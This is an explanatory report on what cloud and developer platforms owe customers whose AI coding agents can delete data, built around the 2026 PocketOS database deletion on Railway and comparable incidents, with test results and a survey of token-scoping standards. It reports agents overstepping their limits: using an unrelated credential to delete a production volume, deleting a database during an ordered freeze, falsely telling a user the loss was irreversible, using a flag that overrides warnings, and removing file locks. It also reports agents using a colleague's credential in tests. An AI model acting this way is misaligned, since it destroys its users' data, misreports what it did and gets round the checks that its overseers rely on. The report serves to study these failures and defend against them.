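# What cloud and developer platforms owe customers whose AI agents can delete things: scoped credentials, confirmations and recovery commitments

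## What is being asked of cloud and developer platforms, and why?

Cloud and developer platforms, such as Amazon Web Services, Railway, Supabase and GitHub, host or manage other people's software, data or code. Customers can control it through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send commands to the platform. The platforms built these APIs for people and for scripts, which run the same commands each time. AI agents now use them too. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, running commands and sending API requests. It generates each step from the results of the last one, so nobody can review the whole sequence beforehand.

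Some of the commands an agent can run are destructive operations, meaning that they remove or overwrite data or infrastructure and no equally simple command reverses them. Customers have asked platforms to guard against mistaken ones with credentials that are narrow by default, a confirmation step before the operation runs, and published commitments on recovery. These requests concern agents doing ordinary work that their users authorised. Agents trained or told to attack raise different problems.

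### From a user's request to the platform

When an agent deletes something, the request passes through several companies' products. The user gives a task to a coding tool, such as Cursor or Claude Code, in which the agent runs. The coding tool sends the task to a model, often another company's, along with standing instructions (the system prompt) and material from the user's files. The model returns text, and the coding tool runs the parts formatted as commands. A command sent to a platform needs a token, a secret string that authorises API requests. An ordinary token is a bearer token, so anyone who has it can use it. If the token is valid and its scope (the limits on what it may do and where) covers the request, the platform carries the request out.

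A platform cannot tell from a valid token whether a person, a script or a model wrote the request. Abdelwahab works at Railway, which hosts applications and databases. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, he describes the rule Railway's API has always followed: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". A mutation is a command that changes something. Scripts that deploy software depend on this rule.

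A user can also stop a bad command by reading it before approving it, and the maker of the coding tool can block commands that look dangerous. But those precautions cover only requests that pass through that user or that tool. A check on the platform's own servers covers every request, whatever sent it, which is why customers have complained to platforms as well as to the makers of coding tools.

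Under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model, a cloud provider secures its service and customers secure their own use of it. Railway's guide to locking down a production project follows this model, leaving customers to choose the narrowest workable token, assign team roles, set up two-factor authentication and keep secrets safe. On that reading, the customer is responsible for an agent that holds a valid token, but the customer can choose only among the tokens the platform offers, knows only what the platform discloses about them, and cannot add checks to the platform's servers. Those limits were central to the best-documented case of 2026.

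### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Those businesses depended on a live production database that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, kept on Railway. He used Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, which he described as Anthropic's flagship model.

On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers test changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes Crane's post on X about what happened next. The agent searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach a service. The agent used it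 to send Railway's API a single volumeDelete command with the identifier of the volume (a persistent disk) that held the database. By Crane's account, Railway's servers deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

Abdelwahab prints the same command and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, so customer and platform agree on the mechanism. Reports disagree slightly on the date. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* for ABC News, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would make it Saturday the 25th. Crane published his post that Saturday and said in it that the deletion happened the previous afternoon, the 24th.

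Deleting the volume also deleted the backups that PocketOS could see. Railway had listed this among the caveats in its documentation in February: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane restored the service from the newest copy he could still reach, which was three months old. Three months of reservations and new sign-ups were missing on a Saturday morning, while drivers were arriving at rental desks to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Stripe kept billing his newest customers, although the restored database had no record of their accounts.

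Railway recovered the data. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates the announcement 27 April, a difference that time zones may explain. It describes the restoration as apparently complete. Computing reports a two-day wait, while Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took thirty minutes from the moment his team connected with Crane, who gave the same figure.

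Both figures can be right, because they start from different moments. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion and Cooper replied. More than thirty hours later, Crane still had no answer on whether recovery was possible. If the restoration took half an hour, most of the two days was spent getting the case to somebody who could do it. A promise that covered only the restoration time would have been little help to a car-rental desk on Saturday morning.

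Abdelwahab implies, but does not state outright, that the engineers restored the data from Railway's offsite "disaster backups". Railway keeps these in addition to the backups that customers schedule, whether or not the customer has configured anything. He says they are meant for hardware failure, natural disaster and the loss of a data centre, but does not mention a customer's own mistaken deletion.

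Much of the press coverage focused on what Crane called the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed its violations, saying that it had guessed, had not verified and had not read the documentation. A language model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other output, from the conversation so far, which here included the record of its commands and an angry question. The explanation fits that record, but it is not evidence of why the model produced the command. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security vendor Keeper Security, who finds the explanation revealing and concludes that access control had failed. The token and the request are enough to support his conclusion without the confession.

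The text has some value as evidence where it quotes a standing instruction against destructive commands. Crane says the wording matches Cursor's published system prompt and his own project rules. If so, the model had been given written rules and the deletion still happened. The quoted rule refers to commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and not to requests to a hosting platform.

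### Where Crane and Railway differ

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", root being the account with unlimited rights on a computer. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four kinds of access. An account token reaches everything its owner can reach, a workspace token reaches one team's workspace, and a project token reaches one environment in a single project. The fourth kind, OAuth, is the standard behind "log in with" buttons and lets a user grant selected permissions to an outside application. Crane's token was an account token. "The right scope existed", Abdelwahab wrote, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest path led to a token with more access than the work required.

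Crane overstated his case, since project tokens did exist. Abdelwahab also overstated his, since Crane wanted a token for managing domains and Railway had none limited to particular operations. If the domains belonged to production services, as custom domains usually do, the narrowest suitable token would still have given access to the production environment. A project token for staging would have kept the agent out of production, but it would not have done the job Crane made the token for.

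Before the incident, mariocodesforfun had already asked on Railway's forum, in *API Token Read Only Access*, whether the API offered read-only access. Someone replied that tokens inherit the rights of the user who creates them, so a customer could invite a second user with a restricted role. That workaround is usable, but only by customers who already know the problem exists.

The two accounts of the backups are closer than they sound. Crane complained that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so a single mistake could damage both. Abdelwahab wrote that the request triggered a cascading delete in Railway's records, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. For two days, PocketOS could not tell whether the backups were gone or only looked unavailable. This weakness had also come up earlier, when tlonny worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from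 volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping a production volume and finding the backups gone too.

In his statement to ABC News, Cooper instead emphasized that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called a legacy endpoint, which lacked the delay Railway applied to other deletions. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deleting one through the API took effect immediately. Anyone with a sufficiently privileged token could still call the legacy endpoint.

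Computing reports that many people on X also blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, one customer thought that others would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. The criticism is reasonable, because Crane stored a powerful credential where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of his data outside Railway. He answered that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, and Railway's reply does not dispute that he was given no warning.

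### Five demands and three obligations

Crane closed his post with five things that he thought any vendor should have in place before it markets agent access to an API that can destroy data:

1. Destructive operations need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email.
2. Customers must be able to limit API tokens by operation, environment and resource.
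3. Backups must not live in the same volume as the data they protect.
4. Platforms must publish service level agreements (SLAs) for recovery, that is, contractual promises with a remedy if the platform breaks them.
5. The system prompt of a coding tool cannot be the only layer of safety, and platforms have to enforce limits in their own tokens and API handlers.

The demands for confirmation, token limits and recovery terms would each require a platform to provide something a customer could test, and they correspond to the three obligations examined here. The demand about where backups are stored belongs with recovery, because a promise to restore data means little if one command can destroy both the data and its copies. The point about system prompts is a reason to address the platform at all. One of Crane's own examples, typing the name of a volume, fails his test because an agent that can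 send a deletion request can usually type the name too.

Stated precisely, the obligations are these.

- **Scoped credentials.** Every token that the platform issues permits only the operations, resources, environment and period that the customer selected, and permits no destructive operation unless the customer selected that as well.
- **Confirmation.** The platform's servers hold a destructive request until a person approves it through a channel that the agent cannot use.
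- **Recovery commitment.** The platform publishes how long a customer can restore a deleted resource, how much recent data may be lost for good and how long restoration may take, and these figures apply to deletions made with the customer's own valid token.

The last clause of the recovery commitment matters because of PocketOS. Planning for fires and failed disks does not commit a platform to restoring data that was deleted with the customer's own credential.

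### Available, on by default, impossible to switch off

A platform can offer any of these safeguards at different strengths, and the argument over PocketOS repeatedly confused them. A safeguard is *available* if a customer who knows about it can take some action to get it. It is *on by default* if customers have it without doing anything and must act to remove it. It *cannot be switched off* if neither the customer nor anyone holding the customer's token can remove it.

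Platforms often let customers limit what a token can do, but don't apply those limits by default. DigitalOcean (2024), a hosting company comparable to Railway, replaced a choice between read access and full access with custom scopes. A token could then permit only creating servers or updating firewalls, but the customer has to select those scopes. The log-analysis company Logz.io describes three token roles in *API Tokens*, including a read-only one, but every new token starts as Admin unless somebody changes it.

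Whether Railway fell short in the PocketOS case depends on whether platforms must make narrow tokens the default or only offer them. Railway offered tokens limited to one environment, and the database was deleted anyway. It would have met a duty to offer narrow tokens, except that it did not offer tokens limited by operation. Had narrow tokens been the default, the token in that file would have had no permissions over volumes unless Crane had chosen to add them. The 48-hour delay was standard in the dashboard but absent from the API, so it did not cover software that sent requests directly.

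How much protection a mandatory control gives depends on who can turn it off. Railway's *Guardrails* explains that a policy restricting which code repositories a workspace may deploy from applies to every member, including administrators. However, an administrator can turn the policy off in the workspace settings. The policy is therefore a real barrier to an agent that cannot reach those settings, but a weaker one to an agent working in an administrator's logged-in browser. Requiring a person to approve each deletion would also disrupt customers who delete test databases by script every night.

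### What Railway changed

Railway's first fix was to delay the destruction of volumes deleted through its API. *Changelog #0288*, of 1 May 2026, announced that these would now be soft deletes, which hide the volume at once but destroy it only after 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Abdelwahab describes the delay as covering all deletes and mentions no setting that skips it, so it appears to be nearly compulsory. The delay would have changed the outcome for PocketOS, whose founder noticed the loss within minutes. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

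Neither change seems to cover wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it. On 7 May a customer replaced the volume of a production database by mistake and asked for help (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The customer was told that backups are opt-in and that the 48-hour period applies when a customer deletes the original volume, with an apology in case they had wiped it instead. In August Railway still listed among the limits of its database backups that wiping a volume deletes all of them.

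Abdelwahab promised only to review the user experience for tokens, so that the access each one carries would be obvious. Railway's *Public API*, in its version of 22 November 2026, sets out the choices clearly in a table, but they are the same three tokens and OAuth, with no read-only token and no token limited to particular operations. DigitalOcean had shipped limits by operation more than two years earlier. Railway customers still get the broadest kind of token by selecting "No workspace", a label that a hurried reader could take for the narrowest.

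Customer requests continued in August, when dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. In the pinned answer, a community member said Railway had none and suggested custom instructions requiring the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive. By Crane's account, that kind of safeguard had already failed in April.

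Railway offers finer controls over what people can do. A team member with the Editor role can deploy software but cannot delete services or projects, according to its guide to locking down production. Such controls often don't apply to tokens. A workspace can require every member to use two-factor authentication, but Saraceno, writing for Railway, notes that this doesn't affect API tokens. Railway's *Access groups* explains how to limit members to certain projects, then warns that a workspace token can still reach every project and that customers should treat it as equivalent to administrator access.

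On the Monday after the recovery, Cooper promoted Guardrails, a set of policies for whole workspaces, as "very topical". By late November it had three policies, two restricting public network access and one restricting the sources of deployments. None concerns deletion, and Railway sells Guardrails only to customers who commit to a minimum spend. Railway's *Environment RBAC* describes how customers can close off a production environment from ordinary members, but only on the enterprise plan. A firm the size of PocketOS might well have neither feature.

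An attack in October had a larger immediate effect on old tokens than the promised review. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *Incident Report* that intruders obtained and decrypted stored secrets from at most 1.85 per cent of workspaces, about 100,000. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident* that Railway then invalidated the API and project tokens created before the attack. That would have disabled any forgotten token like the one the agent found in April. Customers who needed replacements chose from the same token types.

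Railway would prefer that agents not use such strings at all, and steers them towards its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which platforms offer tools to AI agents. De Arkland advertised one-click installation for Cursor in a post on Railway's blog. With the OAuth connection, the customer picks which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the tokens are short-lived, both improvements over a permanent token in a file. However, Railway only marks certain MCP tools as destructive and relies on the coding tool to respect the mark and ask the user for confirmation. Railway also says that the default way to connect an editor goes through its command-line program and reuses the login credentials already on the developer's machine.

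## What do other incidents show about which safeguard was missing?

In at least five other cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent doing ordinary work destroyed data or infrastructure. A narrower credential would have prevented all five, although some owners would have had to choose it over a more convenient option. Confirmation would have helped less often, because two of the agents sent their commands straight to a database and one owner had agreed to the deletion.

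### Access that nobody had meant to give

Replit hosts applications that its AI agent writes. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an application around a database of business contacts. He kept both the application and the database on Replit, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, so the product itself gave the agent access. Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing on Replit's servers enforced it or asked Lemkin to approve the deletion.

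In a post that Dhaka Stream quotes, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". An agent whose credential covered only the development database could not have deleted it.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. Replit recovered the data, and Masad described the restoration as a single click, though it is unclear how long Lemkin waited for it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. But according to the same passage, the rollback affects the development environment, so a customer who had just lost production data might not have known whether it applied.

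The facts are more disputed in a case at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In December 2025 one of its services went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard. Amazon replied that the cause was not AI but user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, the set of permissions the engineer worked under. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, had failed, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not dispute the 13 hours.

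Whoever deserves the blame, the agent could delete the environment because the role allowed it, and the two accounts are compatible on that point. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", The Decoder reports. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved.

By default, the coding tool Kiro requests authorisation before any action, an AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. But one of the newspaper's unnamed sources said the engineers had let the agent work without intervention, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. If both statements are true, somebody had turned the confirmation requests off or approved them without much thought. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access,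 so a second person has to agree before an engineer gets in. This controls access more than individual deletions, but it is outside the agent's control.

### A deletion that the owner agreed to

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code destroyed the course platform on the night of 26 February 2026. Grigorev ran the platform on AWS with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys infrastructure according to a written configuration and records what exists in a state file. He wanted to add a second website to the same setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and he overruled the agent when it recommended keeping them separate.

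Fortune (2026) put the disaster down to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev's own account has several more steps. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began creating them again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across. The agent unpacked it, replacing the new state file with the old one, which listed the production infrastructure. The agent then proposed running *terraform destroy*, which deletes everything listed in the state file, because that would be simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev let it run, and the command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with the network, the load balancers and the automatic snapshots.

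The agent used the AWS access on Grigorev's laptop, which covered both projects. He had also put Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He would probably have approved a request to run *terraform destroy* anyway, because he remembers thinking that the proposal made sense. A request that named the production database might have stopped him, since he believed he was deleting duplicates. AWS already offered deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion until someone turns it off, and Grigorev enabled it afterwards.

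Getting the data back took about 24 hours, during which Grigorev had to plan for the possibility that it was permanently lost. AWS's event log listed the latest nightly snapshot, but he could not open it. He told Rootly that he could not file a technical ticket until he bought a higher support tier, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. Support answered in 40 minutes and found a copy that he could not see. AWS restored it the following night, including a table of coursework answers with 1,943,200 rows.

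### Commands that went straight to the database

Two more deletions involved Prisma, a tool that developers use to define and change a database's structure. In both cases, the agent had a connection string, which contains a database's address and password. Prisma used the string to send commands directly to the database, and the agent did not ask a hosting platform to delete anything.

In late July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal website on Supabase and let it repair the database's structure unsupervised. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, a Russian news article, that the agent ran *prisma migrate diff*, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison Prisma can use a "shadow database", a disposable copy in which it replays earlier changes. The agent gave the production database's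 address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, according to Madden (2026) in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for the company that makes Prisma.

All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared entirely because the old change history did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from partial backups and other copies. Developers can also make this mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, azarapersi reported the same mistake and did not mention an agent. Railway replied that it could not restore the data.

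Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused to run its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. On 17 July, Prisma (2026) announced that the check now also covered *prisma db push --accept-data-loss*. The wipe on Supabase, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates to eleven days later, used a different command. This kind of check covers only the commands its maker has thought to include.

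Madden describes another case, in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed at production. Prisma's warnings blocked the command, but the error message included the flag that would override them, and the agent used it. Madden concludes that sterner warnings will not help and that the dangerous commands must be removed. His employer was promoting a version without those commands, which gave him a reason to argue this, but the case does support his point when warnings include instructions for overriding them.

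### The cases against the three safeguards

Each judgement below assumes that the platform enforced the safeguard and that the customer had not opted out.

| Case | Scoped credentials | Confirmation | Recovery commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Prevented: a token for domains needs no rights over volumes | Prevented: Crane had no reason to approve deleting a volume | Reduced: the data came back after two days of uncertainty |
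| Replit, July 2025 | Prevented: the agent was working in development | Prevented: Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Reduced: Lemkin believed that the loss was permanent |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Prevented: Amazon itself blames the role | Prevented, if the reviewer had refused | No difference: the harm was an outage, not lost customer data |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Prevented, if the credential had covered only the new website | Uncertain: Grigorev agreed to the deletion, but a request naming the database might have stopped him | Reduced: he waited 24 hours and paid for support |
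| Prisma, 87 tables | Prevented, if the settings file had held only a development credential | No difference, unless the platform also checks commands inside the database | Unclear: Madden gives no outcome |
| Claude Opus 5 on Supabase, July 2026 | Prevented, if the credential had excluded production | No difference, unless the platform also checks commands inside the database | Reduced: the developer had to recover or rebuild most of the content without help from the platform |

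The evidence in the first column is weaker than it looks. At PocketOS, Replit and AWS, the agent had access that its task didn't require and that nobody had knowingly given it, so narrow defaults would have been enough. Grigorev and the Supabase developer gave their agents access deliberately. The Supabase agent's job was to change the database's structure, which requires a credential that can damage some database. That database didn't have to be the production one, but a platform can't stop a customer from pasting in the production address.

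The entries in the confirmation column depend on where the deletion request is sent. A platform that held every deletion sent to its own API for confirmation would still have missed both Prisma cases, because ordinary database commands do not pass through that API.

### How often agents overstep in tests

Several research groups have measured how often agents exceed what a user authorised, even when no one is attacking the agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding tools with six models on 500 ordinary tasks, in about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. In the paper's illustrated example, three of the four tools deleted the passwords.

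A run counted as "overeager" if the agent changed something outside the authorised scope or read a file marked as sensitive. The permission prompts were off. The three models that ran in all four tools gave these rates:

| Coding tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
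| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. Stopping to ask did not seem to reduce task completion much. OpenHands finished about 75 per cent of its tasks and Claude Code about 70 per cent, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

These rates include reading a sensitive file as well as wiping a folder, so they are not deletion rates. When people rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of task. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs when the prompt did not. When Qu and colleagues varied other features of the tasks as well, the gap shrank to 2.6 percentage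 points.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate, 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, but its test was designed to provoke overstepping. The software steered each agent towards the kinds of task where it had already gone wrong, added wording that encouraged it to overstep, and counted any file the agent created unasked. OpenHands, the most cautious tool in the earlier test, had the highest single rate, 57.2 per cent with GLM-5. The two tests used different models and scoring, so their results do not contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason not to rank coding tools by either.

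In October, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reported that the worst-performing agent modified unrelated files in 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks. It also found unrequested test scripts and drafts in up to 79 per cent of runs on system tasks, but these are a nuisance at most.

The test closest to the PocketOS incident used three more recent models. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model write the user's and computer's responses from there. In one scenario, the agent has to upload code, its own credential fails, and a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. The true tendency may be higher, because in some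 sessions the agent never came across the credential.

File permissions were much less effective. When a file that the agent needed to edit was read-only, all three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. This is defensible if the file was made read-only by mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against changing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never bypassed the protection, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. Written instructions therefore work on some models, but whether they protect a customer depends on which model the coding tool uses.

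The workarounds also show that a platform's check may not stop an agent that has the rights to remove it. The agents in the tests had those rights, as does an agent that holds an administrator's token. In one session without the written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra found that the first command for unlocking the file had failed, identified a second lock and removed that as well. Grigorev had told Rootly a similar second-hand story about an agent that could not run a blocked deletion command and wrote a small program to do the same thing. He concluded that an agent should have no access to production in the first place.

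About seven in ten of the 900 runs got the lowest possible score for overreach. There is also little research on unrequested actions during ordinary tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, listed only one paper that measured them, the one by Qu and colleagues.

### What the incident record leaves out

This evidence doesn't show how likely an agent is to delete a customer's database. Calculating that would require knowing how many sessions give agents the power to delete production data, and no public figure exists. The tests don't provide an estimate either, because every test puts the agent in a tempting situation, and nobody knows how often real work does.

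We also know about most of the cases because the person who lost data wrote about it. Crane was in a dispute with his supplier and Grigorev blamed himself, and their accounts reflect this. The press reported the AWS case from unnamed sources, and Amazon disputes much of it. The record leaves out companies that lose data and don't disclose it.

Press coverage adds less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the past months' data, and AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026), a copy of a news article, predicted weeks of reconstruction. Both articles relied on Crane's early account, but Railway recovered the data within days.

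Public registers of AI incidents inherit these problems. The AI Incident Database had filed five reports under the Replit case and three each under PocketOS and the Supabase deletion, although the PocketOS failure disrupted car-rental desks and the Supabase deletion affected a hobby project. It also groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first one reported, so it can have far fewer entries than there were events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its monitor of AI incidents from news. In its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the summary and the classification are both labelled "AI generated". The entry records significant data loss, doesn't mention the recovery, and lists real estate as an affected industry. Anyone counting incidents from such entries would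 need to check them by hand.

The cases are also biased because when a narrow token or an approval step stops a deletion, there is nothing for anyone to post about. Better reporting would not fix this. The cases can therefore show which safeguard was missing when data was deleted, but not how often the same safeguards work or fail on platforms that already have them.

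## Do scoped credentials limit what an agent can do?

A scoped credential limits an agent more reliably than a written instruction does, because the platform's servers reject any request outside the scope, whatever the model generates. But the limit applies only to requests made with that credential. If the agent can also get a broader token or a database password, it can do whatever that token or password allows.

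### How a platform decides whether to carry out a request

Each request must pass two checks. Authentication identifies the token's account and rejects expired or revoked tokens. Authorisation then compares the request with the token's scope.

Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* includes a demonstration that any customer can run. The customer creates a token that can only read one project's settings. A request for the project's details succeeds, but a request for a description of its database fails with the code 403 ("forbidden"). Both requests pass authentication because the token is genuine, but the second fails authorisation.

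Several sets of rules can apply to one request. On AWS, a role lists what its holder may do, a session policy can narrow that role for a single piece of work, and a permission boundary sets a ceiling that the customer's security team controls. In its guidance on agents, AWS explains that only the permissions that all these rules allow take effect:

effective permissions = role ∩ session policy ∩ permission boundary

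Adding a rule can remove permissions but never add any. For example, if an agent's role allows deletion but its session policy is ReadOnlyAccess, a standard AWS policy, the agent can't delete anything.

### What a scope can specify

The most familiar kind of limit is on which operations a credential allows, such as reading, creating or deleting. OAuth 2.0 expresses these limits as short labels called scopes, and each platform decides what its labels mean. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer and member scopes for projects, and each allows what a person with that role could do. Customers who asked Railway for a read-only token can get something close this way, but only through an application that uses OAuth.

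A single permission can combine harmless operations with destructive ones. On Supabase, the permission to change a project's settings lets a token both restart and delete the project. A customer who wants an agent to restart stuck projects therefore can't use the token's permissions to stop it from deleting them.

A scope can also specify the resource, such as one database or one domain, and the environment, as Railway's project tokens do. Supabase has separate permissions for development and production branches, which are copies of a project. OAuth's labels are clumsy for naming individual resources because a platform would need a new label for every database. Railway instead asks users to pick workspaces or projects on the screen where they approve the application.

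An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application describe the access it wants in more detail. It is defined in RFC 9396, one of the numbered documents that set out internet standards. On an imaginary hosting platform, a request to manage one custom domain might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "domain_management",
      "locations": ["urn:example:hosting-api"],
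      "actions": ["add", "remove"],
      "identifier": "bookings-domain",
      "environment": "production"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `type` field determines how the platform interprets the other fields. The `locations` field names the API that will receive the token, `actions` lists the operations, and `identifier` specifies the resource. RFC 9396 lets platforms add other fields, as this one has done with `environment`. The format offers protection only if the platform checks each field every time someone uses the token.

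Token lifetimes vary widely. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after one hour, according to its instructions for agents, while a full-access Supabase token made a year ago can still reach a project created today. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends setting an expiry date, and GitHub removes tokens that nobody has used for a year. Short lifetimes protect against forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS, but they do little about mistakes made during a task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each request correctly from removing permissions once the agent has finished with them.

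A token can also name its intended recipient, called the audience in the standards. A service should reject a token meant for another service, so that a company providing one of the agent's tools can't reuse the token elsewhere. Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets software trade one token for another with a different audience or a narrower scope. Limiting the audience does little to prevent mistaken deletions on a platform like Railway, where requests to change a domain and to delete a volume go to the same API.

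The last dimension is whether a token is bound to a particular holder. Railway's sample response shows that its OAuth tokens are still bearer tokens. The Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard, RFC 9449, ties a token to a private key. The software signs a short statement with that key for every request, and the platform checks the signature. An agent that finds only the token in a file can't use it, but the binding doesn't help if the agent also finds the key or can run the program that signs requests.

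Workload identity avoids storing a permanent secret. Instead, a system checks where a program is running and issues it a short-lived certificate. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for such identities. In September, the US standards agency NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

### Counting what a token exposes

Suppose an account has 18 environments with five resources each, and every resource supports four operations: read, create, change and delete. A token for the whole account allows 18 × 5 × 4 = 360 combinations of resource and operation, while a token that can only add and remove one domain allows two.

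| Token | Resource-operation pairs | Deletions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account, every operation | 360 | 90 |
| Whole account, reading only | 90 | 0 |
| One environment, every operation | 20 | 5 |
| One domain, adding and removing | 2 | 1 |

The domain token cuts the number of pairs by more than 99 per cent and leaves one possible deletion, which an agent could still carry out by mistake. This token would have been enough for the task Crane created his for. Supabase offers a similar permission to manage custom domains, which a customer can limit to one project.

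The count is only a rough guide to risk, because it gives reading a log the same weight as deleting a production database. In the middle rows, a read-only token for the whole account exposes more pairs than a full token for one environment, but it can't delete anything. Which one is safer depends on whether the customer is more worried about leaked data or lost data. Neither is narrower than the other, so more than one token may satisfy a rule that platforms issue the narrowest workable one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in real catalogues of permissions.

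### Acting for a user without using the user's token

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete some old test servers. If the agent has its own identity, the platform can issue it a token that names the engineer as the user and the agent as the party acting for them. RFC 8693 provides a field for the latter. The platform can then allow only actions that both the engineer and the agent are permitted to take, and log both identities. The customer can also revoke the agent's access without locking out the engineer.

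If the agent uses the engineer's own token, the platform's records show only the engineer, and any rule that stops the agent from deleting servers also stops the engineer. Coding tools on laptops usually work this way. According to AWS, developers often give them their administrator credentials or even a production role. Companies gave people those broad rights expecting them to use their judgement.

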